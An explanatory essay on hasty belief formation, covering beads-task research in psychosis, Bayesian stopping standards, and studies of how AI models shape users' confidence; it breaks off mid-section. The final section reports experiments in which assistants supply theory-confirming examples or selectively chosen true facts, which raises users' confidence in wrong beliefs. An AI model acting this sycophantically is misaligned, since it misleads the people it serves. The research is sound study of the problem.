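# Can conversational assistants slow hasty belief formation?

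## Jumping to conclusions and how psychologists measure it

Jumping to conclusions means deciding with unusually little evidence. Suppose a woman writes to an old friend in the morning and has no answer by evening. She decides that the friend is angry with her, remembers a remark at dinner last month that would explain it, and sends a second, colder message. Her evidence was the silence, which a lost phone or a bad day at work could have caused just as easily. Someone who had seen the friend that day could have told her more, but she had already stopped looking. The commitment point is the moment when a person stops gathering evidence and adopts a belief or acts on it.

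She might well discuss this with an AI assistant before sending the second message. The assistant's only information about the situation is what she types, so if it replies that the friend does sound resentful, she has no new evidence, though the reply may feel like a second opinion. An assistant's tendency to agree with or validate what the user already thinks is called sycophancy. The assistant could instead ask what else might explain the silence, or suggest a way to find out. Whether that would help her depends partly on why people decide early, and most research on that question comes from the study of psychosis.

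In psychosis, a person loses touch with reality in some respect, usually through delusions or hallucinations. Murphy, Krkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal*, define delusions as fixed beliefs that contradict the evidence. Delusions are a key symptom of schizophrenia, but some people in the general population report them too. Dudley (1996), in the doctoral thesis *Reasoning biases and delusions*, points out that in practice clinicians seldom check a patient's belief against the facts and mostly judge whether it sounds plausible. Dudley mentions a woman whom clinicians considered deluded because she reported threats, although somebody really was threatening her.

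Many psychologists therefore treat delusions as the far end of a range that runs through the whole population. They use questionnaires to measure delusional ideation, meaning delusion-like thinking in patients and non-patients. The most common one in this research, the Peters et al. Delusions Inventory, has items such as "Do you ever feel as if there is a conspiracy against you?" Anyone who answers yes then rates how distressing the thought is, how much it preoccupies them and how firmly they believe it.

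### The beads task

Huq, Garety and Hemsley (1988), in *Probabilistic judgements in deluded and non-deluded subjects*, used an older probability exercise to see how much evidence people with delusions ask for. Ross, McKay and colleagues (2015), in *Jumping to conclusions about the beads task?*, describe the classic set-up. The participant sees two jars, one with 85 pink beads and 15 green, the other with 85 green and 15 pink. The experimenter hides the jars and shows beads one at a time, apparently drawn from one of them. After each bead, the participant either names the jar or asks for another bead. The experimenter has fixed the order beforehand, so everyone sees the same sequence and the luck of the draw cannot explain why one person stops sooner than another.

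The 1988 sample was small: 15 patients with active delusions, 15 with disorders other than schizophrenia and 15 controls, according to *A Proposed Probabilistic Method for Distinguishing Between Delusions and Other Environmental Judgements*, a later paper on therapy. Huq and colleagues found that the patients with delusions asked for less information than either comparison group and were more certain of their answers.

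Most of the procedure now runs on a computer. In Dudley's version, the screen first shows each jar with its colours sorted, so the proportions are obvious, and then shows the same beads mixed. Participants are told that the computer has picked a jar at random and that each bead goes back before the next draw, which keeps the proportions constant. They do a short practice session before the real trials. They may stop whenever they like, but they are told to stop only when certain, and the experimenter then asks whether they are completely sure.

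Researchers score the task in two ways. Draws to decision is the number of beads a person asks for before deciding. Extreme responding means deciding after two beads or fewer. *The Stress of the Street for Patients With Persecutory Delusions*, for example, uses this cut-off to classify someone as jumping to conclusions. Neither score measures whether the answer was right. With 85:15 jars it usually is, because two beads of the same colour make it about 97% likely that they came from the jar with mostly that colour. "Extreme" refers to how little caution a person shows relative to the instruction and to other people.

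A harder version uses jars with a 60:40 ratio. Each bead gives less information, so people who attend to the evidence should ask for more beads, while people who are merely impulsive should stop as early as before. Dudley tested both ratios with people who had delusions, people with depression and healthy controls, 15 in each group. A second experiment, with groups of 15 or 16, used the 60:40 ratio with different material. In one task, participants saw pupils' first names and judged whether a school was mainly for boys or for girls. In the other, they saw comments such as "selfish" or "kind" from a survey about a person very like themselves and judged whether the survey was mostly favourable. The table gives the mean number of items participants saw before deciding, in conditions where earlier items stayed on the screen.

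| Group in Dudley's experiments | Beads, 85:15 | Beads, 60:40 | School names, 60:40 | Comments about oneself, 60:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with delusions | 2.5 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| People with depression | 4.5 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| Healthy controls | 4.9 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 7.3 |

The patients with delusions were the hastiest group in every column, but they doubled their draws when the beads became less informative, so they were responding to the evidence. Forgetting does not explain their haste, because they stopped just as early when the previous beads remained in view. Dudley also ran trials in which nobody could answer until ten beads had appeared. In these trials the patients mostly chose as the others did, though at the easy ratio they gave 5 wrong answers in 60 trials, compared with 1 for the depressed group and none for the controls. One patient who answered wrongly explained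 that the black beads were more magnetic and would be attracted to the top of the jar. The patients also changed their minds about as readily as the other groups when contrary beads followed, so the difference lay in how soon they stopped when they were free to choose.

The fish version replaces jars with ponds and beads with fish, on the theory that a story is easier to follow than an abstract puzzle. In *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making* (Klevjer and Pfuhl, 2023), a fisherman catches fish from one of two ponds, which hold two colours of fish in opposite 80:20 mixtures. After each fish, the participant estimates the probability that the catch comes from each pond, then either chooses a pond or asks for another fish. All ten fish appear whatever the participant does, so choosing early saves no time, whereas in the usual beads task it gets the participant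 to the next task sooner.

Emotional versions of the task are closer to the beliefs people argue about with themselves. In Dudley's survey task, every group wanted fewer items than in the school task. The drop looked largest among the patients, but it did not differ significantly between groups. *Bayesian reasoning with emotional material in patients with schizophrenia* compared 30 patients who had delusions with 32 controls and measured how far their probability estimates were from the correct ones. Emotional material made both groups less accurate. That matters for the woman with the silent friend, who has no diagnosis and is reasoning about whether someone likes her.

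### What the meta-analyses found

Dudley, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Psychosis, Delusions and the “Jumping to Conclusions” Reasoning Bias*, gathered 55 studies, 33 of which, with 1,935 participants, compared people with psychosis and healthy people. On average, people with psychosis made a decision after 1.4 fewer beads than healthy people, a difference of about half a standard deviation (g = −0.53, 95% confidence interval −0.69 to −0.36). Compared with people with other mental health problems, they decided after 1.7 fewer beads (g = −0.58).

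With a gap of this size, the two groups still overlap a great deal. If draws followed a bell curve, which they do only roughly, a randomly chosen patient would stop sooner than a randomly chosen healthy person about 65% of the time. Extreme responding, which means deciding after one or two beads, occurred in about 29% of healthy people and 48% to 60% of people with psychosis, depending on the comparison. Hasty deciding on this task is therefore common among people who will never have a delusion, and roughly half of patients do not show it. Dudley and colleagues conclude that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for psychosis. They knew of no study that had followed hasty but healthy people over the long term.

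Jumping to conclusions is linked less strongly to delusions than to psychosis. In eight studies, patients with current delusions drew only 0.6 fewer beads than patients without them, and the reviewers rated this evidence as low quality. Extreme responders had higher odds of delusions, by a factor of 1.52 according to the review's abstract and 1.81 according to its results table. Also, 31 of the 33 studies in the main comparison were too small to detect even a medium effect reliably, and only three studies in the whole review reported that the tester did not know who was a patient.

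Ross and colleagues asked whether people with more delusional ideation draw fewer beads. They obtained the raw data for 38 samples, totaling 2,238 people, and recalculated the correlation in each so that selective reporting in the original papers could not distort the result. The correlation was −0.10 both overall and in the general population. Among people with current delusions it was −0.13, with an interval wide enough to include zero. A correlation of −0.10 means that one measure accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other.

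Ten years later, even that small association looked doubtful. In *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation*, Doherty, Weber and colleagues (2025) reviewed 42 studies with 7,604 participants, most of them from the general population. They included studies that used fish, box and survey tasks as well as the beads task. They found no meaningful relationship between jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation in the full data or in any subgroup, yet people with current delusions were hastier than the general population. They suggest that either jumping to conclusions has nothing to do with delusional ideation, or the tasks and questionnaires measure one or both of them badly.

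*Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions* (2017), another meta-analysis, concluded that hasty deciding is linked to delusions specifically, and not merely to schizophrenia or to being psychiatrically ill. That conclusion concerns which patients are hasty, so it is compatible with finding no such link in the general population.

Two groups can differ even when the correlation within each is near zero. For example, healthy people might draw about four and a half beads each and patients about three, regardless of their questionnaire scores. The groups would differ by a bead and a half, but the correlation within each would be zero. Ross and colleagues calculated their correlations within each sample, so differences between samples could not affect them.

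Mixing the groups brings the gap back in, but only weakly if patients are rare. Write d for the standardised gap and p for the share of patients in the mixture. The correlation between being a patient and drawing fewer beads is then

d / √(d² + 1/(p(1 − p))).

With d = 0.53 and equal numbers of patients and healthy people, the correlation with patient status is 0.26. If only 6% are patients, roughly the share of people with current delusions in the 2025 review, the correlation is 0.12. Questionnaire scores are only loosely related to patient status, so their correlation with jumping to conclusions would be lower still if patient status were the only link between the two.

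The way studies select patients and count beads also pulls correlations towards zero. Many studies admit only patients whose delusions reach a certain severity, and Dudley and colleagues note that this narrow range weakens any correlation with the number of beads. The number of beads often comes from a single trial, which is a noisy way to rank individuals even when it separates group averages. Klevjer and Pfuhl add that comparing groups and measuring correlations call for different tasks, because a group comparison works best when people within a group behave alike, while a correlation depends on them differing.

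Patients may also stop early because of something that often accompanies psychosis but has little to do with how strong their delusions are.

### Why people decide early

One possible explanation is that patients have a lower threshold for accepting a hypothesis. They would interpret the beads as others do but decide at, say, 80% certainty, where most people wait for 95%. *Active information sampling in health and disease* (Attaallah, Petitet and Husain, 2025) reviews studies that fitted mathematical models to people's choices and found that patients in early psychosis commit with less certainty than controls, even when there is no penalty for drawing another bead. Dudley's results also fit this explanation, because a person with a low threshold would still need more beads at 60:40 than at 85:15, and would reason normally when made to wait for ten.

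A person might also stop early because the first few beads seem more convincing than they are. The number of draws cannot distinguish this from a low threshold, but stated confidence can, because someone with a low threshold stops while still fairly unsure, whereas someone who overweights early evidence feels sure when stopping. The greater certainty that Huq and colleagues reported favours overweighting. So does an experiment in which Murphy and colleagues showed 90 volunteers a sequence of evidence that they could not cut short. The volunteers most prone to psychosis gave less weight than others to the later items. However, Dudley found patients no more confident than controls on a different task, which asked for estimates such as how fast a racehorse gallops. The distinction matters for an assistant because a user who knows that she is guessing may accept a suggestion to check, but one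 who feels certain will see no reason to.

People may also stop early because drawing another bead takes time and attention, even when it is free, and they find this tiresome. According to Attaallah and colleagues, patients in the early stages of psychosis react more strongly than others when experimenters change the price of information, and recent work links an exaggerated sense of that price to apathy. In people who have been ill for a long time, random variation in how they combine evidence plays a larger part. Healthy people are inconsistent too, tending to gather too little information when it is free or nearly free and too much when it has an explicit price.

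If people stop gathering evidence because it feels tiresome, an assistant that fetches the next piece for them should help. Dudley considered a version of this idea, that patients decide early because they don't much care whether they are right. He objected that depressed patients should then be hasty too, and in his experiments they were not.

Need for closure is the wish for an answer, almost any answer, in place of ambiguity. Dudley suggested that an early decision might relieve patients of an uncertainty they find hard to bear, and that material about themselves would make the wish stronger. The survey task gives this little support, because every group became somewhat hastier and the increase was not reliably larger in patients. Dudley also did not measure anyone's tolerance of ambiguity. The idea is plausible for the woman waiting on her friend, whose discomfort comes mostly from not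 knowing, but these experiments do not establish it.

The evidence is stronger for general cognitive ability. Tripoli, Quattrone and colleagues (2021), in *Jumping to conclusions, general intelligence, and psychosis liability*, gave a single 60:40 trial and a short IQ test to 817 people with a first episode of psychosis and 1,294 controls in six countries. The patients stopped drawing beads sooner than the controls, and IQ accounted for 79% of the difference. A genetic score for IQ also predicted how many beads people drew, but one for schizophrenia did not. Among the patients, stopping sooner was not related to delusions.

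Halverson, Kittleson and colleagues (2026), in *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience*, found a similar result with a different method. They gave 75 patients with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders a fish task and a battery of other measures, then looked for measures that rose and fell together. Draws to decision grouped with verbal learning, working memory and verbal fluency, and that cluster was unrelated to the severity of delusions. This would explain the pattern in the meta-analyses, because patients as a group score lower on cognitive tests and so draw fewer beads, while the strength of their delusions depends on other things.

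Ability is unlikely to fully explain early stopping. The 79% comes from measurements taken at one time, and illness could both lower a person's test score and make them stop sooner, without the lower score causing the early stop. Dudley's three groups had nearly the same estimated IQ, between 104 and 106, yet with the easy jars the patients stopped after about half as many beads as the controls. The IQ estimate came from a reading test, which reflects ability before the illness better than ability at the time of testing. Among the healthy controls of Tripoli and colleagues, those who stopped sooner reported more psychotic-like experiences, even after the analysis adjusted for IQ.

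Confusion about the instructions is probably not the main cause of patients' haste, though some participants may think that the jar changes between draws or that the experimenter wants a quick guess. If confusion were the main cause, practice should shrink the gap between patients and healthy people, but Dudley and colleagues found a larger gap in studies with practice or repeated trials. In those studies the odds of extreme responding were 6.7 times as high among patients as among healthy people, compared with 3.0 times in studies without either. Only 8 of the 21 studies in that analysis included practice or repeated trials, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the direction of the difference still counts against confusion. Attaallah and colleagues regard the explanation as largely ruled out, since patients who have all the evidence in front of them judge probabilities about as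 well as controls.

Testing conditions are a more mundane influence, and researchers have mostly ignored them. Klevjer and Pfuhl compared four samples of Norwegian students, 336 people in all, who did either the abstract task or the fish task, alone or in groups. The average number of draws did not differ significantly between the conditions. The number of extreme responders differed only in the abstract task, where it was lowest among students tested alone. Those students were also the only ones who received money instead of course credit, so privacy may not be the cause. In a meta-analysis that Klevjer and Pfuhl cite, only three of 35 studies clearly reported how people were tested. A laboratory that tests patients individually and healthy volunteers in groups could therefore misjudge the gap between them. Based on the student data, it would probably underestimate the gap.

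Doherty, Ross and Balzan (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Methodological limitations of jumping to conclusions tasks*: participants may follow quite different strategies and still get the same score. One of Dudley's patients used to announce how many beads she would look at before deciding, then stop at that number whatever colours came up.

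## How much evidence is enough before believing something

In the beads task, a person who draws fewer beads than other people has not necessarily stopped too early. Van der Leer, Hartig and colleagues (2014), in *Delusion-Proneness and ‘Jumping to Conclusions’*, give the example that bankers may earn less than film stars without having too little money. To call a belief premature, we need a standard that does not depend on what other people do. Probability theory provides most of that standard for the beads task.

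### What the evidence supports

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. In the beads task, both jars are equally likely at the start, so the odds are 1 to 1. A pink bead comes up 85% of the time from the mostly pink jar and 15% of the time from the other, which gives a likelihood ratio of 85/15, or 5.67. After one pink bead, the probability that the beads come from the mostly pink jar is 85%. A second pink bead multiplies the odds by 5.67 again, to about 32 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. Someone who decides after these two beads counts as an extreme responder but has only a 3% chance of being wrong.

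With 60:40 jars, each bead has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so two beads of the same colour give a 69% probability that they came from the jar with more of that colour. Beads of opposite colours cancel out, so only the lead of one colour over the other matters. Five pink beads and three green ones support the pink jar exactly as much as two pink beads alone. Reaching 97% takes a lead of nine beads.

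The same rule applies to the woman whose friend has not answered, although she has to guess the probabilities. Suppose she would have said yesterday that there was a 10% chance her friend was angry, and that an angry friend would stay silent until evening 80% of the time, while a friend who is not angry would do so 40% of the time. The silence then doubles the odds of anger from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability to about 18%.

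The remark at dinner adds little evidence. She went looking for something that fitted, and she could have found such a remark in most friendships whether or not anyone was angry, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Her warranted confidence, which is the probability that the evidence supports given how it was selected, is still about 18%. To change it substantially, she needs discriminating evidence, which is much more likely under one explanation than under its rivals. An acquaintance who spent the afternoon with the friend might have some.

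### What an error costs and what a check costs

Whether 97% is enough depends on what happens if the belief is wrong. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, derive the probability above which a person should act on a hypothesis:

p* = C / (C + B)

Here C is the harm of acting if the hypothesis is false and B is the benefit of acting if it is true. If a cold message to an innocent friend does four times as much harm as the same message to an angry friend does good, the woman should be at least 80% sure before sending it.

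She can use that threshold to decide whether to act on the evidence she has. Deciding whether to check first requires a separate calculation of the expected gain from one specific, realistic observation, such as one more document. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) calls this the expected value of sample information. A check is worth making if this gain outweighs its downsides.

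In the beads task with 85:15 jars, a person who answers after seeing one pink bead has a 15% chance of being wrong. Suppose she may draw exactly one more. There is a 74.5% chance that it is also pink, which lowers her risk of error to about 3%. If it is green, the colours are level and she has to guess, with a 50% risk. Her average risk is 0.745 × 3.02% + 0.255 × 50% = 15%, the same as before. The extra bead doesn't lower her risk because neither result gives her a reason to change her answer. With two mirror-image jars, this is true whenever one colour is ahead and she must answer straight after a single further draw.

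Suppose she stops when two beads agree and draws at most three. The second bead matches the first about three times in four. Otherwise, the third bead breaks the tie and leaves a 15% risk of error. Her overall risk is 2.25% + 0.255 × 15%, or 6.1%, and the plan takes 1.26 further draws on average. It removes 8.9 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile whenever avoiding an error is worth more than about 14 draws (1.255 / 0.089). One further check may therefore be worthless when a plan for up to two is worthwhile, so someone who refuses a second opinion because it would not change her mind may be right about that opinion but wrong to stop.

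Heckerman and colleagues studied the same problem in diagnostic software. Programs of the time usually valued each test as if the user would act immediately after it, so they could stop even when a pair of tests would have been worth the price. They propose ranking the remaining tests, then valuing the best two together, the best three, and so on. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, adds that whether a little information is worthless depends on the form it takes. For example, the second bead reduces uncertainty more than three times as much as a 10% chance of learning which jar it is (0.21 bits against 0.06, by the usual measure from information theory). Yet the bead leaves the risk of error at 15%, while the 10% chance lowers it to 13.5%. For the woman, messaging someone who probably can't help but might know the answer can be worth more than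 another hint.

The table extends the calculation to larger leads and other jars. Each cell gives the probability of being right at that lead, then how bad an error must be, measured in draws, to justify continuing until one colour has that lead.

| Lead of one colour | 85:15 jars | 75:25 jars | 60:40 jars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bead | 85%; 3 draws | 75%; 4 draws | 60%; 10 draws |
| 2 beads | 97%; 14 draws | 90%; 15 draws | 69%; 31 draws |
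| 3 beads | 99.5%; 63 draws | 96%; 37 draws | 77%; 54 draws |

With the easy jars, stopping after two matching beads is the best policy if the penalty for an error is 14 to 63 times the penalty for a draw. The usual beads task sets no penalty for either, which is why Klevjer and Pfuhl say it has no single correct answer.

A belief is premature if, when the person committed to it, some available plan for gathering more evidence would have reduced the expected harm from error by enough to justify carrying out the plan. The definition refers to plans because considering only the next check can mislead. Whether a belief is premature depends only on what the person could have known when she stopped gathering evidence, not on whether the belief turns out to be true.

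### How far ordinary people fall short

Van der Leer and colleagues tested people against this kind of standard by setting both prices. Their 112 students saw fish from one of two lakes with 75:25 mixtures. A correct answer earned 100 points, each fish after the first cost 2 points, and a point was worth 5 pence. The best moment to stop comes from an equation that compares answering now with paying for another fish:

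V(Δ) = the larger of π(Δ) × R and u × V(Δ + 1) + (1 − u) × V(Δ − 1) − c

V(Δ) is the value of having a lead of Δ fish, π(Δ) is the probability of being right at that lead, R is the reward, c is the penalty per fish, and u is the probability that the next fish has the leading colour. The value of each lead depends on the values of neighbouring leads, so the researchers solve the equation by repeated calculation. In this experiment, an error carried the same penalty as 50 fish, and the best rule was to stop at a lead of three, as the table suggests.

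On average, the students stopped 2.57 fish too early. Even the quarter with the lowest scores for delusional ideation stopped 1.9 fish too early, compared with 3.0 for the highest quarter. In one series, the best stopping point was the fifth fish. Sixteen students stopped after the first, 42 after the fourth, 13 after the fifth, 9 after the sixth, and the rest after the second or third. Van der Leer and colleagues conclude that most people jump to conclusions and that delusion-prone people do so to a greater degree.

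By the researchers' estimate, the students missed more than 80% of the extra points they could have earned by stopping at the best time. Answering after the first fish was worth 75 points on average, and ideal stopping added only 10.6, so the students lost about 8.5 points per series, or about 42 pence.

Lu, Yi and Zhang (2019), in *Autistic traits influence the strategic diversity of information sampling*, assess performance on a similar task much more favourably, reporting that 104 healthy young adults earned on average 94% of the maximum expected gain. Much of the contrast arises because Lu and colleagues measured total earnings, and van der Leer's students would have scored about 90% on that measure.

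The maximum that Lu and colleagues used is also lenient, because it assumes a fixed number of beads for each condition. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (Li and Liu, 2026) shows how much a person can gain by using the evidence so far to decide when to stop. In its example, a buyer pays for labels that are each right 75% of the time. If she always buys twenty and follows the majority, she is wrong 0.9% of the time. If she stops once one answer leads by about ten, she still buys twenty on average but is wrong only 0.0017% of the time. The fixed plan buys more labels than she needs in clear cases and too few in difficult ones. Advice such as "always look at five sources" has the same weakness.

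People also respond too little to the price of evidence. Lu and colleagues' participants drew too few beads when draws were free or a correct answer was worth 100 draws, and too many when it was worth only 25. Van der Leer's participants drew too few at an intermediate price, where a correct answer was worth 50 draws. In *Autistic children sample costly information with increased variability due to inflexible updating*, which used a child-friendly version of the task, neurotypical children also sampled too little, especially when sampling was free.

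*Cost Evaluation During Decision-Making in Patients at Early Stages of Psychosis* (Ermakova, Gileadi and colleagues, 2019) reports the opposite error, gathering too much evidence. In the experiment, 31 patients and 31 healthy volunteers saw fish drawn from one of two lakes, with opposite 60:40 mixes of colours, and guessed which lake it was. When there was no penalty for seeing more fish, an ideal player would look at all twenty and still be right only 83.5% of the time. When each extra fish lost the player 5 points, and the guess won or lost 100, the ideal was to stop once one colour led by two fish, at only 69% certainty. When the penalty rose with every fish, the ideal was to guess after the first, but participants kept looking. So "most people jump to conclusions" holds when evidence takes little to get relative to the stakes, as is often the case when one message is enough to check a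 belief about a friend.

All these comparisons use the prices set by the experimenter, which leave out the tedium of drawing again. Attaallah and colleagues add that someone who wants to earn the most per hour should sometimes settle for lower accuracy. Even mild tedium could justify stopping earlier. If van der Leer's students found each extra fish as unpleasant as losing another 4 pence, stopping at a lead of two would have been right for them. Answering after the first fish would have been right only if each extra fish felt as unpleasant as losing about another 24 pence.

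Failure to plan ahead could also explain those very early answers. One more fish never helps on its own, so a student who considered only the next fish would see no reason to buy it. Between 13% and 21% of students, depending on the series, bought none. *Reflection impulsivity in binge drinking* describes a model intended to separate these explanations by estimating each person's subjective cost of a draw and their "cognitive noise", which is higher when thinking ahead has less influence on the choice. An assistant could help people who do not plan ahead by proposing two checks together.

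*Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same standard to people who used a conversational agent, classifying them by whether they stopped searching below, within or above an optimal range.

### Five things that are easy to confuse

Thinking carefully can mean taking a long time, looking at many things, consulting independent sources, ending up suitably sure or staying willing to change one's mind. A person can do some of these without the others. *Hopping, skipping or jumping to conclusions?* (Fine, Gardner and colleagues, 2007) compared four measures from beads experiments and found that only the number of beads people drew before deciding reliably distinguished people with delusions from others. The other three measures, certainty and two measures of how people respond to contrary beads, did not.

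Time spent is the easiest measure to observe and the least informative about evidence. In Klevjer and Pfuhl's fish task, hasty and patient people spent about the same amount of time. The woman can think about one unanswered message all night without learning anything about her friend.

The number of items seen is a better guide, but some items are stronger evidence than others. One bead from the 85:15 jars provides as much evidence as a lead of more than four beads of one colour over the other from the 60:40 jars.

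Counting items also assumes that each one adds something new. Suppose three acquaintances each say the friend seems angry, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 3. Starting from even odds, three separate observations would raise the probability to 96%. If all three are repeating one person's impression, they count as a single report and the probability is 75%. Heckerman and colleagues similarly group related findings into one before valuing them. If the acquaintances got the idea from the woman herself, their reports add nothing. Independent evidence is evidence that nobody selected or produced because it fits the user's view, so facts that an assistant picked to suit her theory aren't independent either.

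Confidence is how sure someone feels, which can be well above or below what the evidence warrants. Someone can stop at the right moment and still be overconfident. For example, a player facing a 60:40 bead ratio may sensibly guess after two beads but feel certain instead of 69% sure. Gathering more evidence would not be worthwhile for that player, but a more accurate sense of the odds might be.

Belief flexibility is the ability to consider that one may be mistaken and to think of other explanations. Attaallah and colleagues cite recent findings that it is independent of how little evidence people gather before committing to a belief, so a hasty person may also be quick to reconsider. This affects how much evidence is enough, because an early belief does less harm if the person will drop it when the friend calls the next day, unless she has already sent the cold message.

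### Three difficult cases

Suppose that someone smells gas in her kitchen. She thinks there is perhaps a 5% chance of a leak, and by the time she has gathered more evidence it may be too late. If the benefit of leaving during a real leak is 999 times the harm of leaving needlessly, the action threshold is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak. Under this standard, she should leave at once, even though 5% is too low to warrant believing that there is a leak. A check can also be too invasive to be worth doing. Lu and colleagues give the example of a tumour that doctors could identify for certain only through highly invasive surgery, where it may be better to tolerate some uncertainty and act.

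A different reason to stop early is that the choice is trivial. If two films look about equally good and the worse one would be only slightly disappointing, choosing wrongly may matter less than the effort of reading a single review. In the table, even the first bead from the 85:15 jars is worth drawing only if an error is at least about three times as bad as the effort of one draw. Someone who picks a film at random in this situation is not jumping to conclusions in a way that needs correcting, although she would be wrong to feel sure that she had picked the better one.

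A long conversation is the hardest case for any simple measure of haste. Suppose the woman discusses the silence with an assistant for an hour, and they exchange forty messages that contain nothing new about her friend. Li and Liu describe a pool in which nine out of ten labels are blank, and a blank label leaves the evidence unchanged. The forty messages are like forty blank labels. She has spent far more time and read far more text than someone who decided in a minute, but the probability that her friend is angry is still 18%, so sending the cold message now would be as premature as sending it before the conversation.

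The hour could still help her if she used it to correct how she weighed the evidence she already had. Perhaps she had assumed that a friend who was not angry would stay silent all day only 5% of the time. The silence would then make anger 64% likely. If asked how often this friend is slow to reply, she might remember that it happens on two days out of five, which brings the figure back to 18%.

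## What current assistants do to users' evidence gathering and confidence

The woman in that example spent an hour with an assistant and learned nothing about her friend. She would have been worse off if the forty messages had seemed to contain evidence. Assistants readily supply examples, reasons and facts, and a user who takes them for a fair sample of the truth will grow more confident with each one. An assistant can also bring the commitment point forward without favouring anyone's view, by answering so quickly and completely that the user stops looking.

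### Examples that fit the user's theory

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied selected evidence with a number game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. A player sees the sequence 2-4-6 and tries to work out the rule behind it. Most people guess a rule that is too narrow, such as "even numbers that go up by two", and then try sequences that fit it, such as 8-10-12. These pass, so the player becomes convinced of the guess, although they would also pass under a broader rule.

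In the 2026 version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. The 557 participants played online with an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, they saw a sequence, stated their theory and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and the assistant supplied the other two. The researchers randomly assigned each player to one of five versions of the assistant. One version drew from a prepared list of random even numbers, regardless of the player's theory. Others had instructions to find sequences that fitted the theory, or ones that broke it but obeyed the rule. The default version had instructions to run the game but none about which sequences to choose.

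| How the assistant chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Mean change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To break the player's theory | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the player's theory | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In the fifth version, the assistant enthusiastically praised the player's thinking, again without instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of players found the rule. Flattery was therefore not needed to cause the harm. The default assistant was statistically equivalent to the one that deliberately confirmed people's theories, on both discovery and confidence, though the margins were fairly wide (differences of up to about 12 percentage points in discovery counted as equivalent).

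When players grew more confident, it was mostly in a wrong answer. Among those who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming assistant and fell by 15.8 points with the disconfirming one. Confidence fell by 56.8 points in the random group, but most of these players had started with a false theory, and a sequence like 10-4-28 gave them good reason to doubt it.

More people dropped out of the random group than out of the others, perhaps because random sequences are frustrating. The final confidence rating is missing for 16.1% of the random group, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. These dropouts cannot explain the main result. If every missing member of the random group had kept the same confidence, the group's average change would still have been about −48 points. If a similar share of the group is missing from the discovery figures, and all of those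 people would have failed, the discovery rate would fall from 29.5% to about 25%, still four times the default rate. The difference in discovery between the confirming and the theory-breaking assistants (8.4% against 14.1%) could easily be due to chance.

The task itself is a bigger limitation. It took about five minutes and nothing depended on the answer. The rule also made the effect easier to produce, because every sequence that fits the usual first guess also fits the true rule, so the assistant could always find one that satisfied both. The random assistant had an advantage that no real assistant has, because the researchers gave it a list of sequences generated from the true rule. For the woman and her friend, the equivalent would be fresh observations of the friend. Everyone played three rounds, so the experiment measured confidence after a fixed amount of evidence, not how many draws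 people take before deciding. People who feel surer will presumably stop sooner, but the experiment didn't test this.

Batista and Griffiths also explain mathematically why a sensible person would fall for this. If an assistant really drew from all even numbers, 8-10-12 would be a striking coincidence, so a player who assumes honest draws is right to become surer that the numbers go up by two. The mistake is only in the assumption. Let p(h) be the probability that a user gives to theory h. She names one theory, choosing each with probability p(h), and the assistant produces an example that the named theory predicts. She then updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over all the theories she might name and all the examples she might get,

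average of p(h | example) = p(h).

The examples come from her own expectations, so on average she cannot learn anything from them. Each person still becomes more certain. Suppose 100 people all consider theory A 70% likely and theory B 30% likely. After enough examples, about 70 will be certain of A and about 30 will be certain of B. If B is true, the group as a whole is no closer to the truth than before.

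### Facts that are true but selected

An assistant can have a similar effect without making anything up. Suppose the jars have a 60:40 ratio and a user thinks the beads come from the mostly pink one. If an honest assistant draws one bead and shows it to her, a pink bead multiplies the odds that she is right by 1.5, as before.

Now suppose the assistant draws two beads, looks at both and shows her a pink one whenever it can. If she is right, at least one of the two is pink 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²). If she is wrong, this happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). Seeing a pink bead therefore multiplies the odds that she is right by only 0.84/0.64, or 1.31. If she starts from even odds and sees five such beads, she should be 80% confident. The assistant has shown her only real beads, but if she takes them for random draws, she will be 88% confident.

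The gap grows with the number of beads from which the assistant can choose.

| Beads the assistant sees before showing one | Factor for each pink bead | Warranted confidence after five pink beads | Chance of five pink beads in a row if she is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 1.50 | 88% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 80% | 11% |
| 5 | 1.07 | 59% | 67% |
| 10 | 1.01 | 51% | 97% |

An assistant that can search the web, or recall much of what people have written on a subject, is closer to the bottom row than to the top. It can find five true facts in favour of almost any common opinion, so those facts should hardly change anyone's confidence. By the same reasoning, a contrary fact from such an assistant should count for more than usual. When the assistant that sees two beads shows a green one, both must have been green, which multiplies her odds by 0.44, compared with 0.67 for a green bead from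 an honest assistant.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated long conversations with a sycophantic assistant. The simulated user is unsure which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50%. In each round she states an opinion, choosing each claim with the probability she currently gives it. The assistant privately sees two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the true claim 60% of the time. It then reports one of them, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule. With probability π, the assistant reports whatever will best support the opinion she just stated. Otherwise it picks one piece at random and reports it truthfully.

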